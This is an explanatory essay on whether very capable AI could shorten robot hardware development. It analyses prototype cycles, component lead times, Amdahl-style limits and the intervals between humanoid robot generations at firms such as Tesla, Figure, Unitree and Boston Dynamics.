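# Prototyping cycles and component lead times as limits on AI-accelerated robot development

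## Robot prototypes and the steps of a development cycle

Robot development means designing, building and testing successive versions of a machine until it does its job reliably. Humanoids are robots with roughly the body plan of a person, meant for workplaces and homes designed for people. Much of the recent progress in humanoids and other legged robots came from software, especially controllers that learn to walk in simulation, and AI systems now do a growing share of the work of writing software. Hardware improves more slowly. Engineers build a prototype, run it until something bends, wears or burns out, and change the design, and each round has to wait for physical parts. Researchers disagree about how much very capable AI could speed up this cycle.

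### The parts of a robot

A humanoid's frame, usually aluminium or steel, supports the other parts. Cameras, a motion sensor for balance, and force and touch sensors measure the robot's surroundings and its own posture. Circuit boards distribute power and pass messages between the joints and a main computer. A lithium-ion battery powers the robot for two to four hours, according to *The Humanoid Hardware Value Chain* (Bezold, Moehlenkamp and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA and the consultancy P3.

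Actuators turn the joints. An actuator usually combines a motor, a gearbox, bearings, a position sensor and the electronics that feed the motor in one housing. The gearbox, or reducer, lowers the motor's speed and raises its torque (turning force), because a knee needs more torque at a lower speed than a small electric motor produces on its own. Strain wave reducers do this with a thin, flexing steel cup. They have almost no play (looseness), but the cup fatigues under continuous heavy load. Planetary reducers share the load among several small gears and waste less energy, but they have some play. Cycloidal reducers, which roll a lobed disc inside a ring, withstand shocks well but are expensive to make.

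Hands can account for most of a humanoid robot's actuators. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* lists 28 in the body of Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, and another 50 in its third-generation hands. A conventional factory arm has at most seven driven axes.

Actuators also account for the largest share of the cost. McKinsey puts them at 40 to 60 percent of the cost of parts, which totals roughly $30,000 to $150,000 per robot. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Actuators become new battleground in humanoid robot race* (2026), the market research firm Interact Analysis estimates 30 to 50 percent. Part of the difference probably comes from the robot's other components. RoboticsTomorrow's *Joint actuators* (2025) puts the share at more than 30 percent in a robot with five-fingered hands and expensive sensors, and above 50 percent in some basic versions without hands.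 Bezold and colleagues count hands separately and find that they are the most expensive single item, with the best models costing well over $70,000.

Robot makers tend to design their own actuators because nobody sells quite the right ones. Tesla designs its own motors and gearboxes for Optimus. Agility Robotics started its Digit robot on off-the-shelf motors and ended up modifying them heavily. Figure, a Californian humanoid company, says it designs its actuators, batteries, sensors, structures and electronics in-house and leaves individual components to suppliers. Most makers buy their computers, often Nvidia's Jetson modules, though Tesla adapts the computer from its cars. Many also buy hands as complete units. There are many exceptions to this pattern. For example, the Atlas and Cloid prototypes that Hyundai and LG showed in January 2026 ran on foreign-made actuators. Even makers that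 design a knee in-house still have to wait for bearings and magnets from suppliers.

University robots can be quicker to change than industrial machines because labs can print some of the parts themselves. *Arcadian* (2026) describes a 1.11-metre humanoid that costs about $6,800 and is built from off-the-shelf components, waterjet-cut metal and 3D-printed plastic, so a lab can reprint a broken bracket on a desktop machine. *Demonstrating Berkeley Humanoid Lite* (2025) describes a design in which even the gearboxes are printed. This speed may not carry over to industrial machines. Bezold and colleagues judge that cheap off-the-shelf motors and reducers are good enough for a demonstration but not for real use, and that top-quality ones can cost ten times as much.

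### An overheating knee

A prototype cycle is one pass through design, ordering and making parts, assembly, testing, and finding out what to change. For example, a cycle might aim to fix a knee actuator that overheats, and several groups have published how they dealt with overheating joints. Heat in a motor's windings grows with the square of the torque, so doubling the torque quadruples the heat, and a compact leg sheds heat poorly. The firmware shuts the motor off above a set temperature. In *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid*, Inami, Sato and colleagues (2026) report that this happened after about 50 metres when they first ran their Unitree G1, a 29-joint humanoid, and the robot fell.

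Broadly, diagnosis, redesign and the release of drawings are intellectual work, while the time from the order to the test on the robot is spent waiting on physical processes.

Diagnosing an overheating robot means finding the source of the heat, which can differ between robots. *A Chain-Driven, Sandwich-Legged Quadruped Robot* (Singh, Goswami and colleagues, 2025) reports that the heat in Stoch-3, a 25 kg four-legged robot built at the Indian Institute of Science, came from the knee's motor drivers, the boards that switch current into the motor. *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (Ségas, Opra and colleagues, 2026) traces overheating in the Go2, a smaller four-legged robot from Unitree, to its gait. With a 5 kg load at one metre per second, a learned controller overheated the robot in 19 minutes. The researchers retrained the controller with a penalty on the highest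 temperature that each gait would eventually produce, and the same model of robot then walked for 174 minutes, until the battery ran down. The 19-minute controller had no thermal training, and Unitree's own lasts about two hours without a load, so the ninefold gain probably overstates what most users would see. Still, the retraining required no new parts, whereas redesigning the knee would have taken a whole development cycle without addressing the cause.

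This kind of thinking requires measurements. Ségas and colleagues fitted their thermal model to two runs of more than four hours each on a real robot, much of it spent letting the motors cool. Where a company already has a fleet and good logs, the step can be very short. Figure says that its alert system finds the root cause of a fault in minutes. If that holds for most faults, faster thinking would save little time there.

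If the fault is in the hardware, the engineer chooses a remedy, and each has a drawback. A bigger motor makes the leg heavier. Liquid cooling adds mass, power draw and expense; the humanoid that beat the human half-marathon record in April 2026 used it on its leg motors. Singh and colleagues chose a custom heat sink, a metal block that fits inside the hollow part between hip and knee and carries heat from the driver board to the actuator's outer shell. Choosing and designing a remedy requires no physical work, and software can do nearly all of it.

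The next step is drawing release, in which the engineer freezes the shapes, materials and tolerances and sends the files to whoever will make the parts. After release, fixing a mistake means replacing a part and waiting for the new one, rather than just editing the files.

Lead time is the calendar time from placing an order to receiving the part. It includes the supplier's queue, any wait for restocking, and shipping, so a part that takes an hour to make can take weeks to arrive. In SoTA Letters' *Accelerating Robotics at Software Speed*, Praveen Selvaraj and Ville Kuosmanen, founders of a robotics start-up, say that AI agents write their code while the replacement for a burned-out motor "sits 2 weeks away, once stock is refilled". They sell shared access to robots that somebody else maintains, so they have a reason to emphasize such delays, but the problem is familiar.

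Fabrication time depends on the process. Prototype parts mostly come from computer-controlled (CNC) machining, laser cutting or 3D printing, which work straight from the drawing. Parts made in volume need tooling, such as moulds, dies and fixtures, which must be made first. Figure machined most of its Figure 02 robot, then moved to moulding, die-casting and stamping for Figure 03. According to The Robot Report, the company says parts that once spent over a week on a CNC machine now take under 20 seconds in steel moulds, at a high capital cost. The 20 seconds exclude the time to make the mould. A team still working out its knee design has good reason to stay with processes that are slower per part but allow a change every time. Singh and colleagues designed Stoch-3 around laser-cut sheet metal and printed plastic to save money and fabrication time.

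Assembly needs technicians and every part. The critical path is the sequence of dependent steps that takes the longest, and it sets a programme's earliest completion date, according to *Ten Best Practices*, guidance from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). In an invented example, the new knee needs a machined coupling (8 working days), a revised driver board (12 days) and bearings (3 days), and the team orders all of them on the same morning. Assembly can start after 12 days. Paying the machine shop to finish the coupling in 4 days would not bring that date forward, because the board would still take 12. Getting the board in 6 days would save only 4 days, because the coupling would still take 8. The software team can retrain the walking controller while waiting for parts, without delaying assembly.

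The new actuator usually runs alone on a bench first. *RAIPAL* (2026), a paper on a humanoid arm, gives a typical procedure: drive each joint with a constant current in a room at 20 °C, record the temperature as it rises, and calculate from the curve what load the joint can carry continuously. Motors can take a long time to reach their final temperature, so a short test can mislead. Ségas and colleagues calculate that ten extra watts of heat in a Go2 motor raise its temperature by about half a degree in 20 seconds and eventually by roughly twenty degrees, and they used a 60-minute walk to determine the final temperatures. In *The Open Ant* (2026), a paper on a research robot, the motors pushed for an hour against a weight heavy enough to stall the joints. One knee motor cut out at 72 °C after about 30 minutes, which a ten-minute test would have missed. A second version of the robot used different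 motors, and heat sinks kept them below their 80 °C limit.

Once the knee is back in the robot, testing it requires everything else to work too. Selvaraj and Kuosmanen point out that a robot has hundreds of moving parts and that any single failure stops the whole machine, so a loose connector in the arm can delay a test of the knee. On Stoch-3, the heat sink raised the running time from 10 minutes to 30. Inami and colleagues combined several remedies on their G1, including a penalty on hip torque in training, an automatic speed limiter, and heat plates on the hip, knee and ankle. Because a fall could have damaged the robot, they did not test the measures extensively on their own, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The robot finished a 1,500-metre race, but in the 100 metres it still grew hot enough to trigger the limiter.

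Testing leads directly to the next diagnosis. Further tests of Stoch-3 showed that the knee drivers still overheated, and Singh and colleagues now propose merging the heat sink and the coupling into one finned part. The tests also revealed problems unrelated to heat, as the torso bent where the legs attach and the silicone feet wore out quickly on rough ground.

Most cycles end in a revision of this size. A new hardware generation is a larger redesign that replaces most of the body's main mechanical parts, and makers often save lessons for it. Figure 02 worked for 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* identifies the forearm as the top hardware failure point over more than 1,250 hours of operation. For Figure 03, the company removed a circuit board and the moving cables from the wrist and connected the wrist motor controllers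 directly to the main computer. Figure gives no failure counts, so outsiders cannot judge how often the forearm failed.

### Improving, qualifying and producing a robot

Arguments about how fast robots are advancing often conflate three activities that proceed at different speeds. Improving a design means repeating the development cycle so that the next robot works better than the last. Qualifying a design means keeping it fixed while gathering evidence that it is safe and durable enough to sell, which hardware companies usually do through a series of validation builds. Producing it in volume means setting up suppliers, tooling and a production line that makes the same robot repeatedly.

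Figure's *F.03 Battery Development* credits in-house manufacturing with rapid changes of concept early in the development of the Figure 03 robot's battery. But the finished pack also had to meet a safety standard that covers mechanical stress, repeated charging and discharging, temperature stress and electromagnetic interference, and redesigning a pack does not shorten its charging tests.

Production rates are weak evidence of design speed. Figure went from building one Figure 03 a day to one an hour in under 120 days, a 24-fold rise according to the company, as quoted in eWeek's *Figure’s Humanoid Robot Factory Just Hit a Major Production Milestone*. This faster factory output doesn't show how soon a better Figure 04 could follow.

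Tesla is currently working on all of this at once. The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* reported in September 2026 that output had risen roughly tenfold in recent months, but that Tesla still struggled to build the robot reliably at scale. According to TradingPedia's *Optimus Scale-Up Slows as Robotic Hands Limit Output* (2026), a summary of that report, output rose from several dozen robots a week to several hundred, and the intricate hands were the main obstacle to further increases. The current version also needs substantial work on durability, so Tesla plans to lease the first units to warehouse customers and take them back for mechanical upgrades as needed. Each leased robot also serves as a test, so building more of them can help Tesla improve the design.

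### The claim and the reply

Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* makes the sceptical case that very good AI would reduce the number of prototyping rounds but not eliminate them, and that prototyping and manufacturing for real-world experiments would then become "binding" constraints. On this view, no simulation fully replaces testing whether a touch sensor survives a month of intense use.

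The opposing claim is that much of the waiting comes from small budgets, poor prediction and distant suppliers, so AI-directed teams could test many variants at once, predict more failures and get parts in days. One reader of the Inference Magazine article argued that real AI could pilot remote-controlled robots at least as well as people do, which would make better robot hardware much less urgent.

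## The argument that physical steps cap the speed-up from AI

### Why better software may not be enough

Inference Magazine's sceptical case begins with the shortage of robot data. Language models learned from an enormous stock of text, but no comparable record exists of robots handling objects. Robots can produce one by practising, but they practise in real time and break things, while a language model can fail at a maths problem many times with little consequence. Very capable AI would help, because it could design algorithms that learn more from each example and build better simulated worlds to practise in. Developers would still have to check that each new algorithm works, which eventually requires a physical robot, whereas they can test a better AI researcher entirely inside a computer.

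An essay in Inference Magazine argues that even if AI produced perfectly realistic simulations and the best possible learning algorithm, robots would still fall short of people at many jobs because of their hands. An average man can lift 20 kg in each hand, compared with 9 kg for NASA's Robonaut 2 and 4 kg for the Shadow hand, a five-fingered research model. A human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors, while the two robot hands the essay cites on touch have 17 and 94 sensors. The strength figures are dated, since Robonaut 2 went to the International Space Station in 2011, but the essay emphasizes touch more than strength.

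Closing these gaps would take new inventions. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is funding several, including a skin that conducts more electricity the harder it is pressed, soft materials that contract like muscle, and magnet arrangements that could replace a gearbox. AI could propose materials and sensor layouts, but the models that do this need data from real experiments. According to the essay, prototyping is therefore still likely to determine the pace of development.

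The weakest premise is probably that robots need new bodies. One reader, who admitted to being no expert, thought AI could simply pilot existing machines and recalled a video, perhaps ten years old, of a remotely controlled robot folding sheets and clearing a table. That is weak evidence, but Inference Magazine accepts that better software would make current robots useful for some paid work. Its argument is about robots that can do everything people can, and a warehouse that only needs boxes moved has less reason to wait for better robotic hands.

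Some people who take very fast AI progress seriously accept part of the argument. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, think AI might compress years of AI progress into months. But they write that even AI systems better than people at everything may not speed up technological progress in general very much, because scientific experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulatory compliance all take time.

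In SoTA Letters, Selvaraj and Kuosmanen reach a similar view by sorting robotics work into fast and slow domains. They borrow the idea from the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who thinks a field moves quickly when its work consists of information, and faster still when each generation of its products helps make the next. Training a model is fast, although only a few labs have the data, computers and know-how to do it. Hardware design is mostly slow, but AI agents have begun to draw parts by writing code. Maintaining robots, collecting data by remote control and letting robots learn by trial and error are all slow.

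Selvaraj and Kuosmanen's own example suggests that some of this slowness comes from how labs organise the work. Getting a result on real machines for a new version of a robot's control software now takes days or weeks, because someone has to run it and reset the scene after every attempt. They want to cut that to hours with a shared fleet of robots, without changing the physics.

They also argue that robotics lacks Kurzweil's feedback loop, since a robot does not design or train its successor, just as an Airbus does not help to build the next one. The only exception they allow is the data that a fleet collects. This may be true of today's robots, but a robot that could load a milling machine, assemble a prototype or reset a test would help to make the next one. Another reader of the Inference Magazine essay suggested that people would at first have to do the physical work of building factories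 and running experiments, and that better robots would gradually take over. On this account, the loop of research, robots, energy and factories would speed up until it no longer needed people, so the physical limits would be tightest at the beginning.

### Amdahl's law

The usual way to calculate such a limit comes from computing. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors speeds up only the parts of a program that can run side by side, so the part that must run in sequence limits the total gain. For a prototype cycle, the formula is:

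speed-up = 1 / ((1 - p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the cycle's calendar time spent on thinking, and s is how many times faster AI makes the thinking. The rest of the cycle, 1 - p, takes as long as before. As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1 / (1 - p). *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies the formula to science as a whole. If AI did 40 percent of the work 90 times faster, science would go only about 65 percent faster, and infinitely fast AI would raise that to 67 percent.

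A hypothetical robot has a 26-week prototype cycle, with 8 weeks of design, 8 of waiting for parts, 3 of assembly and 7 of testing. If AI makes design ten times faster, design takes 0.8 weeks and the whole cycle takes 18.8 weeks, which is 1.38 times faster. If design took no time at all, the other steps would still take 18 weeks, and the speed-up would be 1.44. That further improvement in design would save four working days, less than getting the parts a week earlier would save.

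The result depends on which work counts as thinking. If engineers spend two of the seven test weeks working out what the measurements mean, AI could speed up 10 weeks of work instead of 8, and the ceiling rises to 1.63. But many teams design the next version while they are still testing the current one. If half the design work overlaps with testing, the cycle takes 22 weeks even without AI, only 4 weeks of design remain on the critical path, and the ceiling falls to 1.22.

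Amdahl's formula also assumes that the team does the same work as before, only faster. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted work, contrasts this with John Gustafson's 1988 point that people with more computing power often take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. The robot team could likewise still spend eight weeks on design but examine ten times as many designs before ordering parts. The cycle would still take 26 weeks, but it might achieve what used to take two cycles.

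### Fewer cycles and shorter steps

Robot development time is the number of cycles multiplied by the length of each, so there are two ways around Amdahl's limit. AI could reduce the number of cycles, or somebody could shorten the physical steps. The table applies both to the hypothetical 26-week cycle.

| Design | Physical steps | Whole cycle | Speed-up, same number of cycles | Speed-up, half as many cycles |
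|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | 18 weeks | 26 weeks | 1 | 2 |
| 0.8 weeks | 18 weeks | 18.8 weeks | 1.38 | 2.77 |
| None | 18 weeks | 18 weeks | 1.44 | 2.89 |
| 0.8 weeks | 9 weeks | 9.8 weeks | 2.65 | 5.31 |

Halving the number of cycles doubles the gain in every row, so it matters more than any further improvement in design speed. But the number of cycles can't fall below one. If the robot originally needed six cycles, or three years, a tenfold speed-up would mean finishing in 15.6 weeks, while the physical steps of a single cycle take 18 weeks. Even a team that got everything right the first time would therefore have to get parts or finish tests sooner to reach a tenfold speed-up.

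The number of cycles needed may also rise over time. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the steady growth in transistors per chip, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s, because the easy improvements came first. If robots follow the same pattern, some of the cycles that AI saves would go into gains that used to come more easily. The same paper notes that artificial researchers would still have to run experiments and collect data, and that how much this slows them depends on the field.

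Optimists about AI research respond to Amdahl's argument by saying that researchers can run better experiments instead of more of them. AI 2027, a forecast of very rapid AI progress, gives the example of an AI that is superb at choosing experiments but no help in running them. If running experiments takes half of the researchers' time, Amdahl's formula limits the speed-up to a factor of two. AI 2027 argues that progress could still more than double, because the researchers would learn more from each experiment.

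*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a critique of the forecast, replies that research consists of many different activities and that being brilliant at one does not always make up for being slow at another. Its author also expects the skill of choosing experiments to come late, well after the skill of running them. In the comments, the author conceded that the objection had rested mainly on a misreading of the forecast's milestones, which assume AI systems that can do essentially everything an AI researcher does. The concession matters less for robots, because prototyping them involves many vision and physical tasks. One commenter who expected automation to arrive in most areas at about the same time made an exception for such tasks.

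Evidence from real robots is mixed. Retraining the Go2's walking controller made a new knee unnecessary, so good diagnosis can reduce the number of hardware cycles. But on Stoch-3, the engineers were working on heat when their tests also revealed a bending torso and worn-out feet. It is hard to choose the best experiment for problems like these before anyone has noticed them.

Economists can model how far clever choices substitute for slow physical work. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones names three factors that determine how much AI can accelerate a field: the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks. Amdahl's formula includes the first two as p and s, and treats the bottlenecks as being as strong as possible.

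*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) relaxes that assumption. The paper derives a ceiling on research output when AI has unlimited computing power but people still have to do some of the tasks. Putting the physical steps of a prototype cycle in place of the tasks reserved for people gives:

ceiling = 1 / (1 - p)^(1 / (1 - σ))

In this formula, σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution and lies between 0 and 1. It measures how easily extra work of one kind, such as analysis, can make up for a shortage of another, such as testing. When σ is 0, no substitution is possible and the formula reduces to Amdahl's ceiling, which is 1.44 for the invented cycle. The cycle's ceiling rises to 2.09 when σ is 0.5 and to 6.3 when σ is 0.8.

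This transfer from AI research to robots is only an analogy, but it shows where the sceptics and the optimists disagree. They could agree on every duration in the 26-week cycle and still differ by a factor of four on the maximum speed-up. Evidence on σ is thin even for AI research. Chan and colleagues say data are lacking on how strongly the hard-to-automate tasks would constrain progress there.

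### How many researchers a problem can use

The example of the invented robot has so far assumed one team. Very capable AI would amount to a huge increase in the number of researchers. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) examines how many of them research can use. Trammell is head of economics at Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, and the article summarises his longer paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*.

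Doubling a bakery's staff, ovens and flour can double the bread it bakes, but doubling the number of research teams doesn't double the number of discoveries if the teams make the same ones. Extra researchers therefore speed up progress only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

The standard growth models allow for diminishing returns, so doubling the number of researchers need not double the pace of progress. But they assume that each doubling speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many researchers there already are. Under that assumption, technology could advance at any speed, given enough researchers.

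Trammell finds this implausible and gives the example of a robot factory that wants to produce its robots more quickly or cheaply. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to identify possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably over several rounds. With an accurate simulator of the production line, they could test many changes at once, and the factory could make use of more engineers.

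He calls tools like the simulator "parallelization technology", a term that covers anything that helps people or AI systems divide, coordinate and recombine their work, including software that organises teams of AI agents. In his model, the effective research effort is the smaller of the supply of research inputs and the amount that current parallelization technology can put to use. For example, a hypothetical lab might have enough AI agents to do the work of 10,000 engineers, but tools that can usefully divide the work among only 500. Its effective effort would be 500 engineers, and doubling the number of agents would not change that, while tools that could organise the work of 1,000 would double it.

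Trammell thinks that for most of history researchers were scarcer than the capacity to use them in parallel, so past growth is a poor guide to what would happen if researchers suddenly became plentiful. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as effective research inputs, the limit never matters and the standard models hold. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which uses models of this kind, concludes that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns and greatly accelerate AI progress. If parallelization technology improves faster than technology in general but more slowly than research inputs, growth still accelerates, but less sharply. If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating.

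He writes mainly about AI research, where he sees two obstacles to dividing the work, both with counterparts in robotics. One is that experiments have what he calls serial depth, meaning that many computations have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only faster chips shorten each experiment. Similarly, a second prototype gives a robot team a second set of test results, but a month-long wear test still takes a month on each machine.

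The other obstacle is coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they make different plans and learn from each other's results. This should be easier for copies of one AI system than for people, since the copies start with the same knowledge and can share their records without years of training. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from replacing human researchers with such copies. But copies also share their blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, and a thousand identical agents might likewise produce very similar designs for a robot's knee.

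This ceiling is not necessarily permanent. Better tools, including better robots, might eventually let people redesign and rebuild factories much more quickly. AI could also speed up research without increasing the number of systems, because each system could develop better "research taste", or judgement about what to try next, much faster than people can. *AI 2027* makes this argument, and it is the most important one for robots because good judgement helps even when tests have to run one after another.

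Nobody has established how quickly parallelization technology improves when people invest in it, a question Trammell calls important and barely studied. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a well-defined task, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. The results would show the group size at which extra agents begin to duplicate each other's work, and how much that size grows with better coordination tools. The experimenters would have to separate the effect of duplication from the effect of the task getting harder as the easy improvements run out. The longer paper also suggests going through the history of improvements to NanoGPT to work out which ones researchers could have found at the same time and which could only have come one after another.

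The experiment with agents would reveal little about robots, since the agents would never have to wait for a part. The historical method could work for robots too, at least for projects that publish what they changed and why. Stoch-3 has examples of improvements that can be made in parallel and of improvements that depend on a test result. Different engineers could stiffen its torso and replace its feet at the same time. But the team had to build the heat sink and run the robot to learn that the fix was not enough. Without a thermal model that could predict this, a larger team would have had to wait for the same test.

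## How long robot makers take between hardware generations

Robot companies rarely publish how many prototypes they built or what they changed in each, but they do announce new hardware generations. The time between generations is therefore the best measure outsiders have of how fast robot bodies change.

The table lists eleven intervals from five companies. Most dates are the month the company first showed the robot. Figure 01 is dated to October 2023, when Figure released video of it walking. Tesla began producing its third-generation Optimus in Fremont, California, in October 2026, before formally unveiling it, so the table uses the production date.

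| Robot | Earlier generation | Later generation | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Dynamics Atlas | Hydraulic, July 2013 | Lighter hydraulic, February 2016 | 31 months |
| Boston Dynamics Atlas | Lighter hydraulic, February 2016 | Electric, April 2024 | 98 months |
| Boston Dynamics Atlas | Electric, April 2024 | Production version, January 2026 | 21 months |
| Unitree Go (four-legged) | Go1, June 2021 | Go2, July 2023 | 25 months |
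| Unitree H (humanoid) | H1, August 2023 | H2, October 2025 | 26 months |
| Tesla Optimus | Prototype, September 2022 | Gen 2, December 2023 | 15 months |
| Tesla Optimus | Gen 2, December 2023 | Gen 3, October 2026 | 34 months |
| Figure | Figure 01, October 2023 | Figure 02, August 2024 | 10 months |
| Figure | Figure 02, August 2024 | Figure 03, October 2025 | 14 months |
| 1X NEO | Beta, August 2024 | Gamma, February 2025 | 6 months |
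| 1X NEO | Gamma, February 2025 | Home version, October 2025 | 8 months |

The median interval is 21 months. If each prototype cycle took 26 weeks, as in the invented example, about three and a half cycles would fit in a generation. At least one research line kept a similar pace twenty years ago. Fujitsu released its HOAP humanoids in 2001, 2003 and 2005, though they were much simpler machines, and the second stood only 48 cm tall.

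The median is based on so few intervals that leaving out 1X, which makes home robots, would raise it to 25 months. Excluding 1X is arguably justified because its three NEO robots look more like refinements of one soft-bodied design than new machines.

### Chinese and Western firms

The only two Chinese intervals, both from Unitree, are 25 and 26 months, longer than the Western median of 15. However, in a July 2026 release, the market research firm TrendForce credits China's mature supply chain with letting its companies iterate faster than Western competitors, and names Unitree as one of its two main examples (GlobeNewswire, 2026).

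Both could be right, because Unitree adds new models as well as replacing old ones. Between the H1 and the H2 it also released two smaller humanoids, the G1 in May 2024 and the R1 in July 2025. Over that period, Unitree released a new humanoid about every nine months. Each one needed its own frame and joints, so the count gives some indication of how much design work the company can do, but a customer who wanted a better H1 still had to wait more than two years.

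TrendForce gives no dates for hardware generations. It reports that Agibot, another Chinese company, went from 1,000 robots to 5,000 in about a year and from 5,000 to 10,000 in three months. These numbers measure production, so, like Figure's faster factory, they are weak evidence of design speed.

### What an unveiling date measures

An unveiling is a marketing event, and it can come well before or well after the engineers freeze the design. Figure presented its plans for Figure 01 in March 2023, seven months before the video of it walking. The interval to Figure 02 is 17 months counted from the presentation and 10 months counted from the video. Companies also have reasons to hold back a finished robot. According to the Dutch technology site Dutchcowboys, Tesla says that competitors watch it closely and copy what it does, and that it adjusts its plans accordingly.

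Generations also overlap. A company that needs 24 months to develop a robot but starts a new one every 12 months, with two teams taking turns, would unveil a robot every year, and an outsider would conclude that development takes a year. The second team would halve the interval between robots without making any part arrive sooner, but it would have to settle much of its design before the first team's robot had finished testing. Some overlap is likely at Figure, which had only 14 months between Figure 02 and Figure 03 and spent 11 of them running the older robot at BMW.

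Companies choose their own names for hardware generations. Agility Robotics has called its humanoid Digit since 2019 and has redesigned it more than once, so it has no clear generations to count and is not in the table. The Robot Report labels the Atlas of January 2026 "version 3", although it is the fourth in the table. 金融界's *特斯拉疑似泄露Optimus第三代设计 量产版外观更趋成熟* (2026), a Chinese financial news item on leaked images of Tesla's third-generation Optimus, compares it with a "Gen 2.5". Counting Gen 2.5 as a generation would split Tesla's longest interval in two.

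### What changed inside the robots

The biggest change in the table is Boston Dynamics' 2024 switch from a hydraulic Atlas to an electric one. The older robot moved its joints with pressurised fluid, which takes a pump, valves and hoses, while the new one has an electric motor at each joint. Very little of the old body could carry over, which may partly explain the long interval. The interval was also long because the hydraulic robot was a research machine, and Boston Dynamics spent much of those eight years teaching the same body to run, jump and do backflips. The 98 months therefore mostly reflect how long the company was content with its hardware.

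Optimus changed in a different way, as Tesla replaced bought parts with its own. At its September 2022 event, Tesla showed one robot that walked using partly off-the-shelf actuators and another, with actuators Tesla had designed, that was not yet ready to walk. Fifteen months later, Gen 2 walked on Tesla's actuators. For the third generation, much of the effort has gone into the hands, which according to 金融界 have 22 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving), twice as many as the Gen 2 hands. The leaked images, which came from files in Tesla's Android app, also show fuller joint covers and tighter body panels, the kind of changes a company makes when it wants to sell a robot rather than demonstrate one.

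Figure's step from its second robot to its third was partly a change in how the parts are made. Moving from machined to moulded and stamped parts means redrawing most of them. Although a customer might see little difference in what the robot can do, the engineers are designing nearly a new robot and have to test every new part.

### The fastest first builds

Some companies report building a first robot in much less time than the median interval. *Humanoid takes seven-month path to HMND 01 Alpha* (Oitzman, 2026) describes a London start-up, Humanoid, that says it went from concept to working prototype in seven months for a wheeled robot and five months for a two-legged one. The article gives 18 to 24 months as the traditional length of a hardware development cycle, so the claimed speed-up is 2.6 to 4.8 times.

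The robot maker Humanoid mostly credits simulation for its development speed. Its engineers compared six leg designs in Isaac Sim, Nvidia's robot simulator, looking at the torque each joint would need, where the mass would sit and how stable the joints would be. They chose the actuators before making any parts. They also used simulated camera images to place the sensors where they would leave fewer blind spots. During the mechanical work, the software team could run its control programs on a virtual copy of the robot with the same interfaces as the real one. The company says it can train a new control policy from scratch and have it running on the physical robot in about 24 hours.

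The leg study is a good example of AI-style tools reducing the number of prototype cycles. It is hard to say how many cycles it saved, because engineers would have ruled out most of the six designs with simpler calculations and built only one or two. At 26 weeks a cycle, avoiding just one wrong choice of leg would have saved about half a year, roughly as long as the two-legged robot took in total.

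There are several reasons to discount the claim. The times come from the company, and the article is largely about Nvidia's products, which Humanoid uses and is helping to develop. Oitzman does not say whether the traditional 18 to 24 months ends with a first working prototype or a product ready to sell. If it ends with a product, the comparison is unfair, because HMND 01 Alpha is an early prototype, with the wheeled version in customer trials and the two-legged one still a research machine. The two-legged robot probably also benefited from work on the wheeled one, which has the same payload and the same family of Nvidia computers.

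Seven months is about 30 weeks, or slightly more than one cycle of the invented example. The simplest reading is that Humanoid got a usable robot on its first or second attempt, without necessarily running each step much faster than anyone else.

Companies were also building first prototypes quickly before the current generation of AI tools. Engineered Arts, a British company that had been making humanoid performers for years, started work on its Ameca robot in February 2021 and showed it on video ten months later, on 1 December. Ameca cannot walk, so the company avoided the hardest part of building a humanoid. Tesla announced Optimus in August 2021, with a dancer in a robot suit, and showed a walking prototype thirteen months later.

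A first prototype is easier to build than later generations because the team can buy parts that nearly meet its needs, and nobody expects the machine to last. By the second or third generation, the company is usually designing its own actuators, cutting costs and trying to make the robot survive a year of shifts.

### Slipping dates at Tesla

Tesla's Optimus is the best-documented case of delay, partly because the company's chief executive, Elon Musk, announces so many dates. In January 2025 he said Tesla would build 10,000 that year. According to International Business Times Australia's *Elon Musk Says Optimus Robots Will Ship to Customers in 2027*, he told investors a year later that Tesla had "several hundred", mostly for learning, and that the programme was still in research and development.

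The third generation, V3, was late. Dutchcowboys reports that people expected Tesla to unveil it in the first quarter of 2026, and that summer became the likely date when this did not happen. On 24 September, 金融界 still had only leaked images to report. In October, Tesla announced that it had built its first "production-quality" robots, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026). An unveiling at the end of March would have made the interval between generations 27 months, so the slip to October lengthened it by about 25%.

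It is still hard to establish which generation a given Optimus robot belongs to. The Russian article *Маск пообещал робота, который будет убирать посуду и выносить мусор* (2026) cites unnamed sources who claim that the robots coming off the Fremont line are the third generation, and said Tesla was expected to show that version live at an industry summit in early December. *Tesla Aktie*, a German article for investors, notes that the announcement of Tesla's appearance did not specify the generation, and lists the start of third-generation series production among the questions Tesla had yet to answer. In November, Tesla had a "next-generation" Optimus, remotely controlled by a person, hand out snacks at a conference in Austin, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Predicts Tesla's Optimus Robot Will Wash, Dry and Put Away*.

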